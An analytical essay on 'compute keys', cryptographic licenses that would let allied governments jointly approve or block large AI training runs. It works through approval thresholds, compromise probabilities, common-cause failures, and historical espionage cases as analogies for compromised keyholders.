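# Weakest-link security when allied governments hold AI compute keys

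## What a compute key does and which allies might hold one

A compute key is a secret cryptographic key whose signature AI chips would require to start or continue a very large computing job. Several proposals published since 2024 would divide control over such jobs among multiple parties, in some cases national governments. The country where the chips are (the host state) could then not start its largest AI projects until other governments (the keyholders) had signed. Nobody has built such a system. It would be vulnerable because allied governments differ in how well they keep out spies and withstand pressure, and an adversary would target the least secure of them. What the adversary gains depends on what the keys control and how many signatures the chips require, and the proposals disagree on both.

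The main purpose of foreign keyholders is to keep a host government, or a faction within it, from using frontier compute on its own. If the chips can't run without foreign signatures, seizing the data centers is not enough to use them.

### Training runs

The AI systems discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During a training run, chips feed the network enormous amounts of data, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights a little at a time so that the network gets better at its task. Training is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

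The totals are far beyond what one chip can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in a data center drawing 27 megawatts. As a rough estimate, one H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to do this, while 16,000 would take about ten weeks. Belfield projects that by 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of such chips and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people.

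A frontier run depends on thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. This matters for compute keys because whoever can stop the chips can stop the run, and a permission can expire while the run is still going on.

### How a license keeps a chip running

The mechanism uses digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to sign a message, and nobody without that key can feasibly forge the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Every chip can therefore store the public key openly, and only the private key, which is the compute key, needs guarding.

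Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out in some detail how a chip could depend on such signatures. The design scatters thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip. Every block controls some minor but necessary function, such as sending packets of data one way or the other, and keeps a count of how much more work it will allow. A single license passes through the following steps:

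1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, and the function it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip collects these numbers from its blocks and exports them, and the chip's owner would probably be the one to pass them on to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs the number with its private key. The result is the license.
4. The block checks the signature against the public key in its circuitry. If the two match, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
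5. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero the block halts its function, and the chip needs a new license to go on.

Each license works only with the random number that the authorizer signed, so no one can reuse an old license. Petrie puts the chance that a fresh number matches any previously licensed one at around 10⁻²⁵. Having thousands of blocks makes tampering laborious, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the chip. Fitting 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of an H100's silicon.

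Petrie's design makes a chip depend on repeated permission because the owner of a stolen or hidden chip can shield it from any signal to turn it off. The chip stops working unless somebody renews its operating license (a signed, time-limited permission of the kind just described). The emergency shutdown systems that Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji describe in *AI Kill Switches* let an organization rapidly halt a process that is causing harm, but somebody must act to trigger them. If an ally does nothing, for whatever reason, a machine with a kill switch keeps running, while one that needs a license stops when the license expires.

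How often the authorizer must act depends on how much work each license covers. Petrie suggests that licenses should last long enough to restore communications after a break, for example days. If each lasted three days, a ten-week run would need about two dozen rounds of signing. With several keyholders, the chips would require several signatures in each round. The approval rule, written k of n, sets how many, so "six of nine" means signatures from any six of the nine keyholders.

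An important limit of the basic design is that a license covers a chip regardless of the job it runs. The authorizer signs a random number that reveals nothing about what the chip will compute. Petrie leaves licenses for particular models or workloads to future work, along with schemes that need several authorizers to agree. The paper mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as possible authorizers, but doesn't otherwise address who should authorize.

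A government that wants to approve one training run and refuse another needs a more elaborate mechanism. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can monitor the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor could count the operations used to train a model and block unlicensed runs above a certain size. It could also require a signature for one specific run.

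Even this processor would have access only to the computation. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect what somebody means to do with the results, so a model intended to help a faction seize power might look much like any other during training. Keyholders would have to judge the purpose of a run from other information. Sastry and colleagues note that those who vote on a run must learn enough about it to decide sensibly, although some details may be commercially or personally sensitive. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a claim without revealing the facts behind it.

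### What the keyholders would sign

Sastry and colleagues gave an early description of the idea, which they call multiparty control. Chips begin processing a workload only once all the parties have signed it. They compare this to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorized person to open. For a domestic system, they suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body as the parties, so allied governments are involved at most indirectly. They say multiparty control makes it harder for a lone actor to do something with huge effects on everyone else, but also gives each party with a veto enormous power. They call the proposal speculative and think perhaps only extreme circumstances would justify it.

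Belfield keeps the rule that everybody must sign and places it in a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The states that control the supply of advanced chips would eventually withhold them from countries outside an international inspection regime. Belfield includes multiparty control as one of several features that members could build into chips, because a smuggled chip is of little use to its new owner if the other parties will not approve the job.

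The same paper proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together, but Belfield does not give the allies compute keys. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The United States would probably make the final decisions after notifying or consulting the others, since voting could cause gridlock or leave it outvoted. An unhappy ally could object or withdraw its money and resources. This gives allies leverage, because much of the chip supply chain is in their countries, but it works slowly and does not stop a training run already under way.

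Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two things that governments might sign. One is the set of rules that guarantee processors enforce. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, and a new version would need signatures from all of a small group of "approvers". If the approvers could not agree, a majority could extend the existing rules, so no single approver could make them lapse by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie also consider a k-of-n vote instead of unanimity, but expect major states to insist on a veto. They envisage the approvers as major states or blocs with real bargaining power. Smaller countries might share one collective seat.

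The other thing is the operating license, for which Aarne and Petrie suggest nearly the reverse. A signature from any one of a set of major states could be enough, so all of them would have to agree to shut down someone's chips. This protects chip owners from abuse of the off-switch, but it doesn't restrain a host state in the set, because that state can license its own chips. The companion paper by Petrie and colleagues leaves the choice open, and mentions licenses that need one signature, a majority or all of them. Foreign keyholders serve their purpose only if the host state cannot satisfy the rule by itself.

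### Nine candidate allies

Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026) gives the most concrete list of allies. It proposes an international project, modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The note describes itself as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics.

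Two measures would guard against the United States taking full control once the project had succeeded. First, half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in all the data centers. Second, if technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute the parts among the founding members, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the members to agree, or six if there are nine members.

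The split weights control who can use a model that already exists, and a kill switch can stop a data center but doesn't require anyone to approve its work beforehand, so neither is strictly a compute key. The wording on kill switches also leaves open whether one member can act alone. If it can, the government of New Zealand, or anyone with leverage over it, might be able to halt a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Requiring several members to act together would reduce that danger, but it would also reduce the protection each member gets.

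The voting rules make these devices more important. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight founders a combined 15 percent. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires the consent of two thirds of the founding members for major decisions, but the draft treaty in the appendix mentions only the share of votes. Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so on a plain reading the United States could start one with its own votes. The allies could then physically stop it only as far as the kill switches allow.

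Forethought chose the nine countries for trust and leverage. The first five belong to the Five Eyes alliance and already have arrangements for sharing sensitive intelligence. The other four are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. Leverage is a sensible reason to include a country in the project, but it is little evidence that the country can protect a key. Forethought also accepts that more actors could make information security harder.

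### How close the technology is

Some parts of such a system are more developed than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for controlling or monitoring AI chips and rated each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs received the lowest rating, "speculative", which Ansari gives to concepts without a clear path to implementation. The review found no prototype and lists basic questions that remain open, including how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, what the chips should do when a signatory fails to respond, and how much delay the signing would add.

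Off-switches inside chips fare somewhat better. Ansari puts them in the "requires R&D" class, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Some of the groundwork exists in commercial products. Nvidia's H100, for example, has keys fused into it at the factory and checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. Resisting a state that has the chip in its own laboratory is much harder. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years to get enough of the chips into use. On those figures, a program that started at the end of 2026 would deliver between 2032 and 2034. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing will remain concentrated enough for a few governments to impose such features only until about then.

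Interest in AI shutdown powers grew quickly during 2026, though mostly in forms without a foreign keyholder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes monitoring and shutdown systems at AI companies, which run in software under the company's own control. The chip-level operating license that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put forward in 2024 was still a proposal, and existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attack. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that a bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of the most powerful models, with fines of up to $20 million a day. That would concentrate the power to stop AI systems in one department of the host government,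 which is nearly the opposite of what foreign compute keys are for. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have not yet made clear who would order a shutdown or exactly what it would shut off.

It is also uncertain whether the allies want a key. In September 2026 the British government, one of Forethought's nine, rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The objection in that headline is that Britain would still be at the mercy of superintelligent systems created in the United States. This is a fair objection to a switch that reaches only British computers. A compute key for American chips would address it, but Washington would first have to agree to provide one.

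## How the approval rule decides what one compromised ally can do

If Washington gave its allies compute keys, an adversary who reached those keys could block a legitimate run, meaning one that the keyholders want. The adversary could also help authorize an illegitimate run, meaning one that the keyholders would refuse if they were informed and free to choose, such as a run meant to help a faction seize power. For a fixed number of keyholders, changing the approval rule to make one of these failures harder makes the other easier.

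An adversary can influence how a key is used through compromise or coercion. Compromise means secretly controlling the key, its custodian (the person or office that guards or uses the key for a government), or what the custodian sees. Coercion means using threats or punishment to make a government sign or refuse against its own judgment. The adversary needs the same number of keyholders with either method.

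### Blocking sets and authorizing sets

Under a k of n rule, the chips start a run once k of the n keyholders have signed, so an adversary needs k signatures to start an illegitimate run. This minimum number of keyholders is the authorizing set. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) proves, for one scheme in which several parties jointly guard a signing power, that a group smaller than the threshold cannot produce an authorization the system accepts and learns nothing about the unused secrets. A corrupted group that reaches the threshold can authorize anything. The paper treats this as the intended limit of the scheme, since the cryptography cannot distinguish honest signers from corrupted ones.

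The blocking set is the smallest number of keyholders whose refusal or loss stops a run. If r of the n keyholders drop out, the run stops when fewer than k remain, so the smallest blocking r is n − k + 1. Under six of nine, three refusals leave six signers, which is still enough, and a fourth stops the run. (Aarne and Petrie describe n − k votes as enough to block, which is one too few.) *Distributed Symmetric Key Establishment* (2022) gives the same two thresholds for a quite different system, which distributes encryption keys through intermediaries called security hubs. An adversary needs k hubs to learn the sender's key and n − k + 1 to stop the protocol from working.

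The number of keyholders needed to forge approval for a run and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of keyholders. With nine keyholders the sum is ten, so requiring one more signature means an attacker needs one more keyholder to forge approval and one fewer to block the run. A five-of-nine rule makes both numbers five. Raising both requires adding keyholders.

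Some incidents can help forge an approval or help block a run, but not both. A thief who secretly copies an ally's key can sign with the copy, but the ally can still sign, so the theft alone doesn't block the run. A fire that destroys the key, or an election that brings in a government opposed to the run, helps block the run but cannot help forge an approval.

Counting governments also works only if each has one vote. Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States' 52 percent share would let it block any decision that needs two thirds of the votes, but not pass one on its own. Each founder counts equally in a decision to decrypt the model's weights, so the United States would need three other founders to block it.

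### When the weakest ally decides the outcome

*The Weakest Link Fallacy*, a short essay on computer security, rejects the common saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. It argues that engineers who design secure systems properly don't build them as chains but include spare capacity, as in a plane that can lose an engine and stay in the air.

Whether a group is only as secure as its weakest member depends on how its members' efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three basic cases, in which a system's reliability depends on the sum of people's efforts, the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). If all nine allies must sign, security against blocking is a weakest-link case, because an adversary needs to compromise only the least secure ally. Security against forgery is a best-shot case, because the adversary needs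 all nine signatures, including the most secure ally's. If any one signature is enough, security against forgery depends on the least secure ally and security against blocking depends on the most secure.

Petrie points to a similar reversal inside the chip. An attacker usually has to succeed only once to defeat a computer system's defenders, but the chip's thousands of security blocks reverse this.

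When a rule requires more than one approval but not all of them, security depends on allies who are neither the easiest nor the hardest to compromise. Suppose nine allies hold keys and six must approve a run. To block a run, an adversary would compromise the four easiest targets, so the difficulty depends on the fourth-easiest. To forge an approval, it would need the six easiest, so the difficulty depends on the sixth-easiest. In general, when k of n keyholders must approve, forgery depends on the k-th easiest target and blocking on the (n − k + 1)-th.

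When approval requires six of nine allies, spending more on security for the three most secure does nothing against an adversary who ranks the targets correctly, because that adversary never needs to compromise them. Better protection for the weakest ally increases the total effort an attack takes, but the adversary still has to compromise the fourth-weakest ally to block an approval, or the sixth-weakest to force one.

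### Nine keyholders, one of them weak

Adversaries don't know the true ranking, and luck matters, so it helps to give each ally a probability of being compromised. In this example, eight of nine keyholders each have a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, and the ninth has a 20 percent chance. The example assumes for now that these events are independent, so compromising one ally doesn't change the odds for the others, and that each compromise lets the adversary sign or refuse at will. The percentages are invented for illustration, not estimates for any country.

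When the probabilities differ between keyholders, the chance that an adversary compromises at least m of them is

P(at least m) = Σ ( ∏ pᵢ for every i in A × ∏ (1 − pⱼ) for every j not in A ),

where the sum runs over every group A of m or more keyholders. Put in words: list every group large enough, work out the chance that the adversary compromises exactly that group and no one else, and add up the results. For blocking, m is n − k + 1. For forgery, m is k.

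Under unanimity, an attacker needs to compromise only one ally to block approval. The chance that all nine allies stay secure is 0.98⁸ × 0.80, or about 68 percent, so the chance that an attacker can block is about 32 percent. If every ally had a 2 percent chance of being compromised, that figure would be about 17 percent. The weak ally therefore roughly doubles the risk, but the eight stronger allies would still pose a considerable risk without it. Forging an approval requires compromising all nine, which has a probability of 0.02⁸ × 0.20, or about five in a quadrillion.

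For six of nine, the sum is easier to do by treating the weak ally separately. Blocking takes four compromises, which can happen in two ways:

1. The adversary compromises the weak ally (20 percent) and at least three of the other eight (0.0415 percent). Together that is 0.0083 percent.
2. The weak ally holds (80 percent), but the adversary compromises at least four of the other eight (0.00105 percent). Together that is 0.0008 percent.

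The total probability is about 1 in 11,000 a year. The same method gives roughly 1 in 28 million for forgery with six compromises. The table shows the results for several rules.

| Approval rule | Blocking set | Authorizing set | Yearly chance that someone can block | Yearly chance that someone can forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 9 | 32% | under 0.000001% |
| 8 of 9 | 2 | 8 | 3.8% | under 0.000001% |
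| 7 of 9 | 3 | 7 | 0.24% | under 0.000001% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 6 | 0.009% | 0.0000035% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 1 of 9 | 9 | 1 | under 0.000001% | 32% |

Much of the benefit of relaxing unanimity comes from the first step. Allowing approval with one ally missing cuts the chance of a block from 32 percent to under 4 percent, while forging an approval still requires compromising eight allies.

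The weak ally still matters when six of nine allies must approve. It is among the compromised allies in about nine tenths of the cases where an adversary can block approval. Bringing it up to the others' standard would cut the blocking risk from 0.009 percent to 0.002 percent, but few governments would exclude an ally over a difference that small.

The best rule depends on how bad each failure is. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, study the same choice for a cryptocurrency owner, who loses money if a thief collects enough signatures or if the owner can no longer do so. They write the rule as a fraction τ of the signatures. The owner's chance of reaching it is 1 − aτ²/2 and the thief's is 1 − bτ²/2, so when b is high, the thief's chance falls sharply as the rule gets stricter. The fraction that minimizes the expected loss is √((b − a)/ab). With their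 sample values, a = 1 and b = 2.5, this is 0.77, which would mean seven of nine signers.

Counterintuitively, better security for each signature in their model is a reason to require more signatures, because the higher threshold then stops thieves with relatively little downside for the owner. Similarly, allies that protect their compute keys well might be able to accept a rule closer to unanimity.

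Two of the model's simplifications fit allied compute keys poorly. First, it treats a permanent lockout as being as bad for the owner as a theft, whereas a blocked training run may mean only a delay and an illegitimate one could be irreversible. This is an argument for a higher threshold than the formula gives. Second, Ray and Saraswathi treat two of three and four of six as the same rule because both require two thirds, though they acknowledge that the two may differ in practice. If each ally has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of forgery is about 0.12 percent under two of three and 0.0002 percent under four of six. When compromises are independent, the number of allies an adversary must compromise matters far more than the fraction.

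### One event that compromises several allies

The tiny figures in the table come from multiplying small probabilities, which is correct only if the compromises are independent. They are probably not independent among allies that share intelligence, buy equipment from the same suppliers and face the same adversaries. A single event, such as a flaw in shared equipment, can compromise several keyholders at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

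Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an event that compromises all nine. Every figure P in the table then becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × P. Under the six-of-nine rule, the risks of blocking and forgery both rise to about 1 percent. The shared event is about 110 times as likely as the four independent compromises needed for blocking, and about 280,000 times as likely as the six needed for forgery. Unanimity no longer makes forgery negligible, because that risk also rises to 1 percent.

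The choice between rules changes as well. The chance of a block is now 1.2 percent at seven of nine and 1.0 percent at six of nine, so lowering the threshold below seven would barely reduce it. The old risk is still the larger one only where one or two allies are enough to block. The chance of a block rises from 32 to 33 percent under unanimity, and from 3.8 to 4.8 percent under eight of nine.

Petrie's list of attacks on chip licensing includes several events of this kind, and they don't all cause the same failure:

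- A weakness in the signature algorithm could let an attacker generate valid licenses without any keyholder's help. This leads to forgery.
- A backdoor that someone inserts while the chips are in design or production could let an attacker get around the licensing circuits, or misuse them to shut out legitimate users.
- A break in the network between the chips and the keyholders stops new licenses from arriving. If it lasts long enough, it blocks a run without compromising anyone.

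Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties to protect against key theft, but a quorum does not help if the algorithm they all use is broken.

A common cause of compromise can do damage without reaching every ally. Suppose four of the eight stronger allies keep their keys in the same model of secure hardware, and an adversary has a 1 percent chance each year of finding a flaw in it. Those four keys would be enough to block an approval under the six-of-nine rule. To forge one, the adversary would need only two more keys from the other five allies. The yearly chance of forgery is then about 0.017 percent, roughly five thousand times what it would be if each ally's risk were independent.

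Milder forms of correlation also matter. For example, each of the eight stronger allies might have a 1 percent chance of compromise in nine years out of ten and an 11 percent chance in the tenth, perhaps because the adversary has a new hacking technique. Each ally's average is still 2 percent, so its average record would not reveal the correlation. But under a six-of-nine rule, the chance of a block rises from 0.009 percent to about 0.16 percent, and the chance of forgery grows nearly 500-fold, to 0.0017 percent. Under unanimity, the chance of a block falls slightly, from 32 to 30 percent, because the compromises are concentrated in fewer years.

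The internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, illustrates this kind of calculation and its limits. The system relies on a root key that anchors the signatures on its records. In *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*, Kolkman (2015) recounts taking part in one of the ceremonies where officials use this key. He quotes a description of the design target, which is a less than one-in-a-million chance that conspirators could compromise the key if 5 percent of the participants are dishonest.

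Requiring several officers to approve would not meet that target on its own. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the hardware that holds the key. If each officer has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 1 in 270. The rest of the protection has to come from other measures, such as separating the officers' roles from those of the staff who run the facility.

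The policy requires the seven officers to come from separate organizations, which should make their failures more independent. But ICANN, the organization responsible for the key, can bypass all seven in an emergency. As Kolkman explains, the smart cards that activate the hardware are kept in the same facility as the hardware. ICANN staff would drill open the deposit boxes, tear the sealed bags and use the cards. They would know the PIN, because the policy sets it to the same published number for every card. The sealed bags make it hard to use the cards secretly, but they don't prevent their use. A compute-key system with a similar emergency route through one government or supplier would be only as secure as that route, whatever its approval rule.

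### How far the figures depend on the inputs

The probabilities above describe what someone could do, not what would happen. They also ignore that different adversaries may have compromised different allies, so the forgery figures are somewhat too high. For example, if two rival powers have each compromised three of nine allies, neither can forge an approval under a six-of-nine rule unless they cooperate. The blocking figures are too low because they leave out coercion, lost keys and honest refusals.

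Compromises that accumulate over time are a bigger problem. The yearly figures assume that every year starts with nine secure keys, which is wrong if nobody discovers the compromises or replaces the keys. After ten years at the same rates, each of the stronger allies has an 18 percent chance of being compromised, and the weak one has an 89 percent chance. Under a six-of-nine rule, the chance that someone can block is then about 15 percent, and the chance that someone can forge is about 0.6 percent. Adding up the yearly chances over ten years would give only 0.09 percent and 0.000035 percent. Ray and Saraswathi reach a related conclusion about keys that become more exposed as their owner uses them. The best threshold rises over time when the attacker's access grows much faster than the owner's decays.

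The results for intermediate rules are also very sensitive to the inputs. If every ally were ten times as secure, with a 0.2 percent chance of compromise for eight and 2 percent for the ninth, the chance of a block would fall about ninefold under unanimity, to 3.6 percent, but about nine-thousandfold under six of nine. If the chance of compromise were instead 10 percent for eight allies and 50 percent for the ninth, the chance of a block would be 78 percent under unanimity and 2.2 percent under six of nine. A 1 percent chance of a common-cause failure would then add less to the six-of-nine blocking risk than independent compromises do, but it would still account for most of the forgery risk, which is otherwise 0.023 percent.

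Some conclusions don't depend on these numbers. The sizes of the two sets follow from the number of keyholders and the approval threshold. Under unanimity, a block is at least as likely as an adversary compromising the weakest ally, however secure the others are. No approval rule can reduce either risk below the chance of a single event that compromises enough keyholders to cause it. The claim that six of nine is thousands of times safer than unanimity against blocking is much more fragile, because it holds only if compromises are unlikely and independent of each other.

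### Aarne and Petrie's three rules

Aarne and Petrie would use different approval rules for different acts. The root key already works this way, since using it takes three of seven people and recovering the master key that protects its backups takes five of seven. Each of their three rules requires a different number of signatures, so one compromised ally could do something different under each.

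New rules for the chips need every approver's signature, so any one approver can block a change. In the example with nine allies, an adversary would have a 32 percent chance each year of being able to veto any change, and almost no chance of being able to forge one. Aarne and Petrie think that making the rules hard to change protects against abuse. They also recognize that the most risk-tolerant approver would determine how cautious the whole system is, since a new restriction needs that approver's consent. A compromised approver could also block new restrictions, and its refusals could look like ordinary disagreement.

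Extending the existing rules could require a majority of approvers. With nine approvers, an adversary would need to control five to block an extension or to forge one, and the yearly chance of that is 0.0002 percent. Aarne and Petrie expect a much smaller group, though, and discuss the case of three major states or blocs. Two would then be a majority, so any two could coerce the third by threatening to let the rules lapse. If two of the three each had a 2 percent yearly chance of compromise and the third had a 20 percent chance, the yearly chance that an adversary controlled at least two of them would be 0.8 percent. A small group also weakens a unanimity rule, because the chance that an adversary controls all three is 0.008 percent, far above the near-zero figure for nine.

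Another option is to let a single approver extend the rules, which makes it nearly impossible to hold the system hostage but allows another kind of abuse. All the approvers might agree on stricter rules after learning of a new danger, while one of them secretly signs an extension of the old rules and keeps using them in some of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. The secret extension gives no new powers, so the damage depends on how dangerous the old rules have become.

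If any one state's signature is enough for the operating license, the authorizing set is one state and the blocking set is all of them. With nine such states, the risks are the reverse of those for new rules. Each year, there is a 32 percent chance that an adversary could license chips that the other eight states want to shut down, and almost no chance that it could shut down anyone else's.

If the same states held all three powers, an adversary who controlled one state could veto a new restriction and keep licensing the chips it was meant to restrict. Under the majority version of the extension rule, the other states could respond by letting the old rules expire. But that would lock every chip in the system, including their own, or at best leave them all running under much stricter fallback rules.

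## Spies and intrusions inside allied governments

No government has held a compute key, so there is no record of spies stealing or misusing one. The nearest evidence is what spies and hackers have done with other secrets that allied governments guard, such as cipher keys, clearance files and intelligence from partners. Six older cases cover most of the positions around a key that an adversary might want to fill. Two arrests in autumn 2026 add to them, though the allegations are so far unproven.

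The kind of access matters more than the spy's rank. A spy who can copy a government's key or get a signature from it gives the adversary one of the signatures needed to authorize an action, while one who can keep the government from signing supplies one of the refusals needed to block an action. Many spies can do neither and only pass on what custodians and ministers read. Sorting the cases this way is a judgment by analogy, since nobody in them controlled an AI chip.

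### John Walker and the US Navy's cipher keys

The closest historical match to a corrupt custodian is John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell secrets. Over the next 17 years, he and the people he recruited sold the Soviets key lists, the secret settings that operators entered into cipher machines so that ships and shore stations could read each other's messages. Designers of such machines assume that an enemy may capture one, as North Korea did when it seized the intelligence ship USS Pueblo in January 1968, so they rely on the secrecy of the keys to protect the messages.

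As custodian of the cipher material on the supply ship USS Niagara Falls, Walker had authorized access to key lists, which he photographed with a miniature camera. After he retired in 1976, he kept getting material from Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman he had recruited who had similar access. He later recruited his brother and son. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, told American officials that the ring had enabled the Soviets to decipher more than a million messages.

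The Navy never noticed Walker's spying. His former wife, Barbara, called the FBI in November 1984, but the office that took her report did little with it at first. Whitworth had written anonymous letters to the FBI earlier that year, offering to expose a spy ring, but he broke off the correspondence before anyone identified him. Agents arrested Walker in May 1985. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

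If Walker had had similar access to a compute key, he could have copied it without his government noticing, and the copy could have been used to authorize AI computation. One copy could also be worth more than any single list of cipher settings he sold, because a compute key might stay valid for years. The Navy changed its cipher settings constantly, so his spy ring had to keep delivering new ones.

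Copying a modern key should be harder, because a government can keep it inside hardware that produces signatures but never releases the key. A custodian like Walker would then have to use the hardware itself to make improper signatures. With the three-day licenses of the earlier example, an illegitimate run would need about two dozen of them, and a colleague might notice any one. Walker was alone when he photographed keys, and after the arrests the United States required two people to be present when anyone handled its top-secret keys.

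A custodian in Walker's position could also block a run by destroying the key. But that would reveal the sabotage at once, and the block would last only until the government replaced the key. An adversary that had taken years to place a spy would probably rather keep the spy hidden, unless it badly wanted to stop the run.

A ring of four spies inside one government, such as Walker's, would still control only one compute key, so under a six-of-nine rule the adversary would need five more governments to start a run. The extra people gave Walker time, since the ring could keep spying after any one member left his job.

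### Officials who decide whom to trust

Few people would touch a compute key, but others would choose those people, inspect the vault and investigate anything odd. In each NATO member, an office called the national security authority has the equivalent role for the alliance's classified information. It controls who may see the information and how the country protects it. Herman Simm became head of Estonia's authority in 2001.

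Herman Simm had been a police officer in Soviet Estonia and held senior police posts after independence. In 1995 he joined the Defense Ministry, and the same year Valeri Zentsov, a former KGB officer, recruited him as a Russian agent. When Estonia joined NATO in 2004, Simm was responsible for guarding the alliance's secrets there and had been working for Russia for about nine years.

Estonian authorities arrested Simm in September 2008, about 13 years after his recruitment, and a court sentenced him the following February to twelve and a half years in prison for treason. News reports at the time traced the discovery to a mistake by his later handler, a Russian intelligence officer posing as a Portuguese businessman. The handler tried to recruit another official, who reported the approach, and Estonia's Internal Security Service then built the case. On that account, the service did not catch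 Simm by finding a fault in his vetting or his handling of documents.

In a compute-key system, Simm's position would be more useful to an adversary than Walker's. An official like Simm could clear a planted custodian, who would then sign on the adversary's behalf. The official could also withdraw an honest custodian's clearance just before a signing round and delay the replacement, which might block a run while looking like ordinary caution. If a colleague reported something suspicious, the report might well go to the same official.

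Simm's post would also have helped an adversary choose its next target. People in such jobs attend alliance security meetings, where they learn how other members protect their secrets. Some of the calculations in the previous section assumed that an adversary can rank the keyholders from easiest to hardest to compromise. A spy in one ally's security office could supply much of that ranking.

Carsten Linke, an official of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, seems to have been close to a similar position. He had worked in signals intelligence, and German media reported that he moved to a post dealing with the security of the service's staff shortly before police arrested him in Berlin in December 2022. Prosecutors alleged that he obtained nine internal documents that September and October, and that a businessman, Arthur Eller, carried them to the FSB, Russia's security service.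 They also alleged that the FSB paid Linke €450,000 and Eller at least €400,000.

The trial of both men for treason opened in Berlin in December 2023. About three months passed between the first alleged delivery and the arrest, the shortest of the cases whose length is public. According to press reports, an allied intelligence service found BND material in Russian hands and alerted Berlin. The alleged deliveries amount to leaking and would not have produced a signature or a refusal. But with a few more years in charge of staff security, Linke could have reached a position like Simm's.

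### Readers of shared intelligence

Keyholders would have to exchange information about the runs they are voting on, and many more people would handle that information than would handle the key. The case of Jeffrey Delisle, a junior officer in Canadian naval intelligence, shows how much allied intelligence one person can access. In July 2007 he walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered his services. His intelligence posts gave him access to Stone Ghost, a network the Five Eyes countries use to share military intelligence. Those countries are five of the nine members Forethought proposes.

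Delisle searched the secure system for material on Russia, copied the text onto a floppy disk, moved it to an ordinary computer and then put it on a memory stick. At home he pasted it into a draft message in an email account that his handlers could also open, so he never had to send anything. The Russians paid him about $3,000 a month.

The Canadian Press reported in 2013 that American officials had told Canada's intelligence service that Delisle, a navy officer in Halifax, was receiving money from Russian agents. The service watched him for months but did not give its file to the police because it feared exposing its methods in court. The FBI eventually alerted the police, who arrested him in January 2012, four and a half years after his first visit to the embassy. He pleaded guilty and received a 20-year sentence.

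Access like Delisle's would have allowed someone only to leak information, but much of what he leaked came from other countries. If keyholders shared details of a training run over a network like Stone Ghost, a person with access in one country could pass on what all the others had written about it.

Requiring more signatures protects the decision to approve a run, but it does not stop an adversary from reading the files sent to keyholders. If all nine keyholders in the earlier example receive the same file on a proposed run, the chance that an adversary can read it in at least one of them is 32 percent a year. That chance is the same whether the chips need one signature or nine, and it rises as keyholders are added.

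A leak of this kind matters because the file may contain not just technical details but also a record that one government is hesitating, or what another wants in exchange for its signature. An adversary who knows that can put pressure on the ally most likely to give way. Keeping the voting governments well informed therefore increases how much a single reader of the file can steal.

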